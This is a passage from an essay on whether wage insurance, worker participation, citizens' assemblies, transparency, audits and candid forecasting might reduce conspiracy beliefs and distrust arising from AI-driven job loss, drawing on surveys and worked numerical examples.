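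This is direct evidence about conspiracy belief, but participants were judging a fictional country. They may simply have guessed, reasonably, that a government that leaves its people exposed to earthquakes has other things to hide. Imagined hardship had no significant effect in the Australian precarity experiment, which asked about participants' real country.

Income support, retraining or wage insurance might reduce the harm from job loss. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who loses a job takes a worse-paid one. If a bookkeeper on $60,000 a year lost that job and took one at $40,000, insurance that covered half the gap would pay $10,000 a year. Adam-Troian and colleagues suggest that socio-economic measures could be effective against conspiracy beliefs, though their surveys didn't test any such measures.

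Job loss from AI differs from a flood because companies build AI on purpose, often with government encouragement, so a support scheme could look like hush money. People who believe that AI companies destroy jobs to make everyone dependent on state payments could take a new monthly payment as proof. Wage insurance is harder to fit into that theory because people receive it only if they work.

Retraining may appeal least to the people who are most afraid of losing their jobs to AI. A translator who expects AI to do all translation, for example, would see little point in a course on translating with AI. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that people who think AI replaces workers favour policies that preserve existing jobs and slow the technology down, while those who think it complements workers support helping workers adapt.

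The pandemic is an imperfect test of whether protecting people during an economic shock limits conspiracy thinking. Relief payments may be one reason Americans' conspiracy mentality didn't rise in 2020, but another possible explanation is that unemployment has little effect on it. A scheme with an arbitrary eligibility limit would allow a fairer test. If wage insurance covered only people aged 50 or over, researchers could compare workers who lost their jobs at 49 with those who lost them at 50, asking both groups about their belief in conspiracy theories and their trust in government.

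Money worries only weakly predicted later conspiracy belief in the year-long study by Marques and colleagues, so wage insurance would probably reduce such belief only slightly, if at all. That would be a poor reason to spend billions on it. The better reasons are that people who lose their income need money whatever they believe, and that voters who judge a government by results may be more willing to accept its AI policy if it protects them.

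### Having a say

If people become suspicious because they feel powerless, giving them some power should help. The Amsterdam metro experiment is some evidence that this reduces conspiracy belief, but the students only remembered being in control, which required nothing of the authorities. Giving people a real say means officials or employers sometimes have to do things they would rather not do. Inviting people to speak but never changing a decision in response could easily make them more cynical.

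Inclusion can also backfire, as it did among the self-uncertain people in the study PsyPost described. An employer who invites nervous staff to meetings about AI may face harder questions, at least at first. Some of those questions will be good, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

People who already believe in a plot may not recognise fair treatment. In data from 90,837 people in 68 societies, Zhao found that those with stronger conspiracy beliefs had less faith that society rewards merit. Three experiments then varied conspiracy beliefs, two about a society (with 403 American and 788 Chinese participants) and one about a hypothetical organisation (with 403 people). In all three, conspiracy beliefs made people think that resources were shared less fairly, whether fairness meant merit, equality or need. These results concern how resources are shared rather than who makes decisions, but they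 suggest that it is better to involve people before a conspiracy theory spreads than afterwards.

The workplace may be the best place to start giving workers who are worried about AI a say. De Witte and colleagues suspected that powerlessness at work explains more conspiracy belief than powerlessness in politics does. An office worker can't do much about what OpenAI builds, but could have a vote on which tasks their employer automates and what happens to the people who did them.

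Citizens' assemblies try to give the public a say on a larger scale. Organisers choose a few dozen people, largely by lottery, who hear from experts, discuss a question such as how to regulate AI, and make recommendations. The lottery doesn't fully determine who takes part, because people can refuse the invitation. Suppose organisers write to 5,000 people who trust the government and 5,000 who don't. If 6% of the first group and 2% of the second accept, the volunteers are 300 trusting people and 100 distrustful ones. Balancing the assembly by age, sex and region may still leave it three-quarters trusting. Organisers could also ask about trust and reserve half the seats for distrustful people, but the people in those seats would still be unusual in their willingness to give up weekends for a government they distrust.

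This also makes it easy to misread surveys of members taken before and after the assembly. If members' average trust rises from 45 to 60 out of 100 while trust among volunteers who didn't get a seat rises by three points, only 12 of the 15 points can be due to the assembly. Even that would be a change in perhaps 60 people. For anyone else's trust to rise, they have to hear about the assembly and believe that it mattered, which depends largely on what the government does with the recommendations, but also on the question the assembly is given. If members may discuss only how to spend a retraining budget, people will be right to suspect that the important decisions are being made elsewhere.

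### Openness and audits

Zhao and colleagues surveyed 300 Americans and found no correlation between seeing AI as transparent and believing conspiracy theories about it (*r* = 0.00). With a sample that size, the true correlation is probably between −0.11 and 0.11. But the survey measured transparency by asking about things such as whether lay people can easily understand AI's decisions. A company could make its chatbot explain every answer and still hide its accidents and lobbying. People who thought AI's interests matched those of humans tended to hold weaker conspiracy beliefs (*r* = −0.19), so showing whom a system serves may matter more than showing how it works.

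Openness about accidents can lower trust, and sometimes it should. When Australians learned of the Medicare breach, they also learned that OpenAI had waited weeks to report it. Average trust is therefore a bad measure of whether disclosure works. Suppose the public trusts a careful AI company and a careless one equally, at 50 out of 100, and new reporting rules raise the careful company's score to 65 and lower the careless one's to 35. The average is still 50, but people now have a much better idea of which company to trust.

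Outside audits are likewise informative only if careless companies fail them. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful and 95% of those pass their audit. If lenient auditors also pass 90% of careless companies, a pass raises the chance that a company is careful from 50% to 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). If strict auditors pass only 20% of careless companies, a pass raises it to 83% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20)). Critics of Anthropic's draft bill feared that companies would choose the most lenient evaluators, in which case it would be sensible for people to ignore the certificates.

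### Reassurance and warning

Critics could fairly call much of this public relations. Most people in Verasight's poll already felt they had little or no say over AI, and a government might tell workers that AI's future is a democratic choice without offering them a vote, a budget or a right to object. If this persuaded people, they would accept the government's authority over AI more readily, even though it had done nothing to deserve it.

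The opposite worry is that honesty does harm. Andreas Raff, Granulo's co-author, warns in AlphaGalileo that heavily emphasizing job losses in public can have "unintended side effects for democracy". But an official who withheld a bleak forecast to protect trust in democracy would be secretly controlling what the public knows, roughly as conspiracy theorists allege. Once the forecast leaked, the loss of trust would probably be greater and more deserved than if the official had published it.

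Warnings don't always make people give up. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, while the risk of extinction had the least. Granulo and colleagues' text about job losses made people less willing to engage, but Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement, which also promised protection, did not. It therefore seems sensible to combine a warning with something people can do or claim.

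When a forecast is uncertain, an official should give the whole range, say which figures are guesses, and name a date for the next update. It also helps to say which decisions are still open. A small country can't decide whether American companies build more capable AI, but it can decide whether its tax office uses that AI and what happens to the staff. A company should tell employees whether it has decided to cut jobs. If it hasn't, it should say who will decide, when, and how staff can influence the decision. It shouldn't promise that nobody will lose their job unless it is willing to put the promise in their contracts.

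Governments can make firmer promises about protection than about jobs. A minister doesn't know whether AI will eliminate 2% or 20% of clerical jobs, but can commit by law to insuring the wages of any clerk who loses their job. If few jobs disappear, the scheme will pay out very little, so the government can commit to it before knowing which forecast is right.
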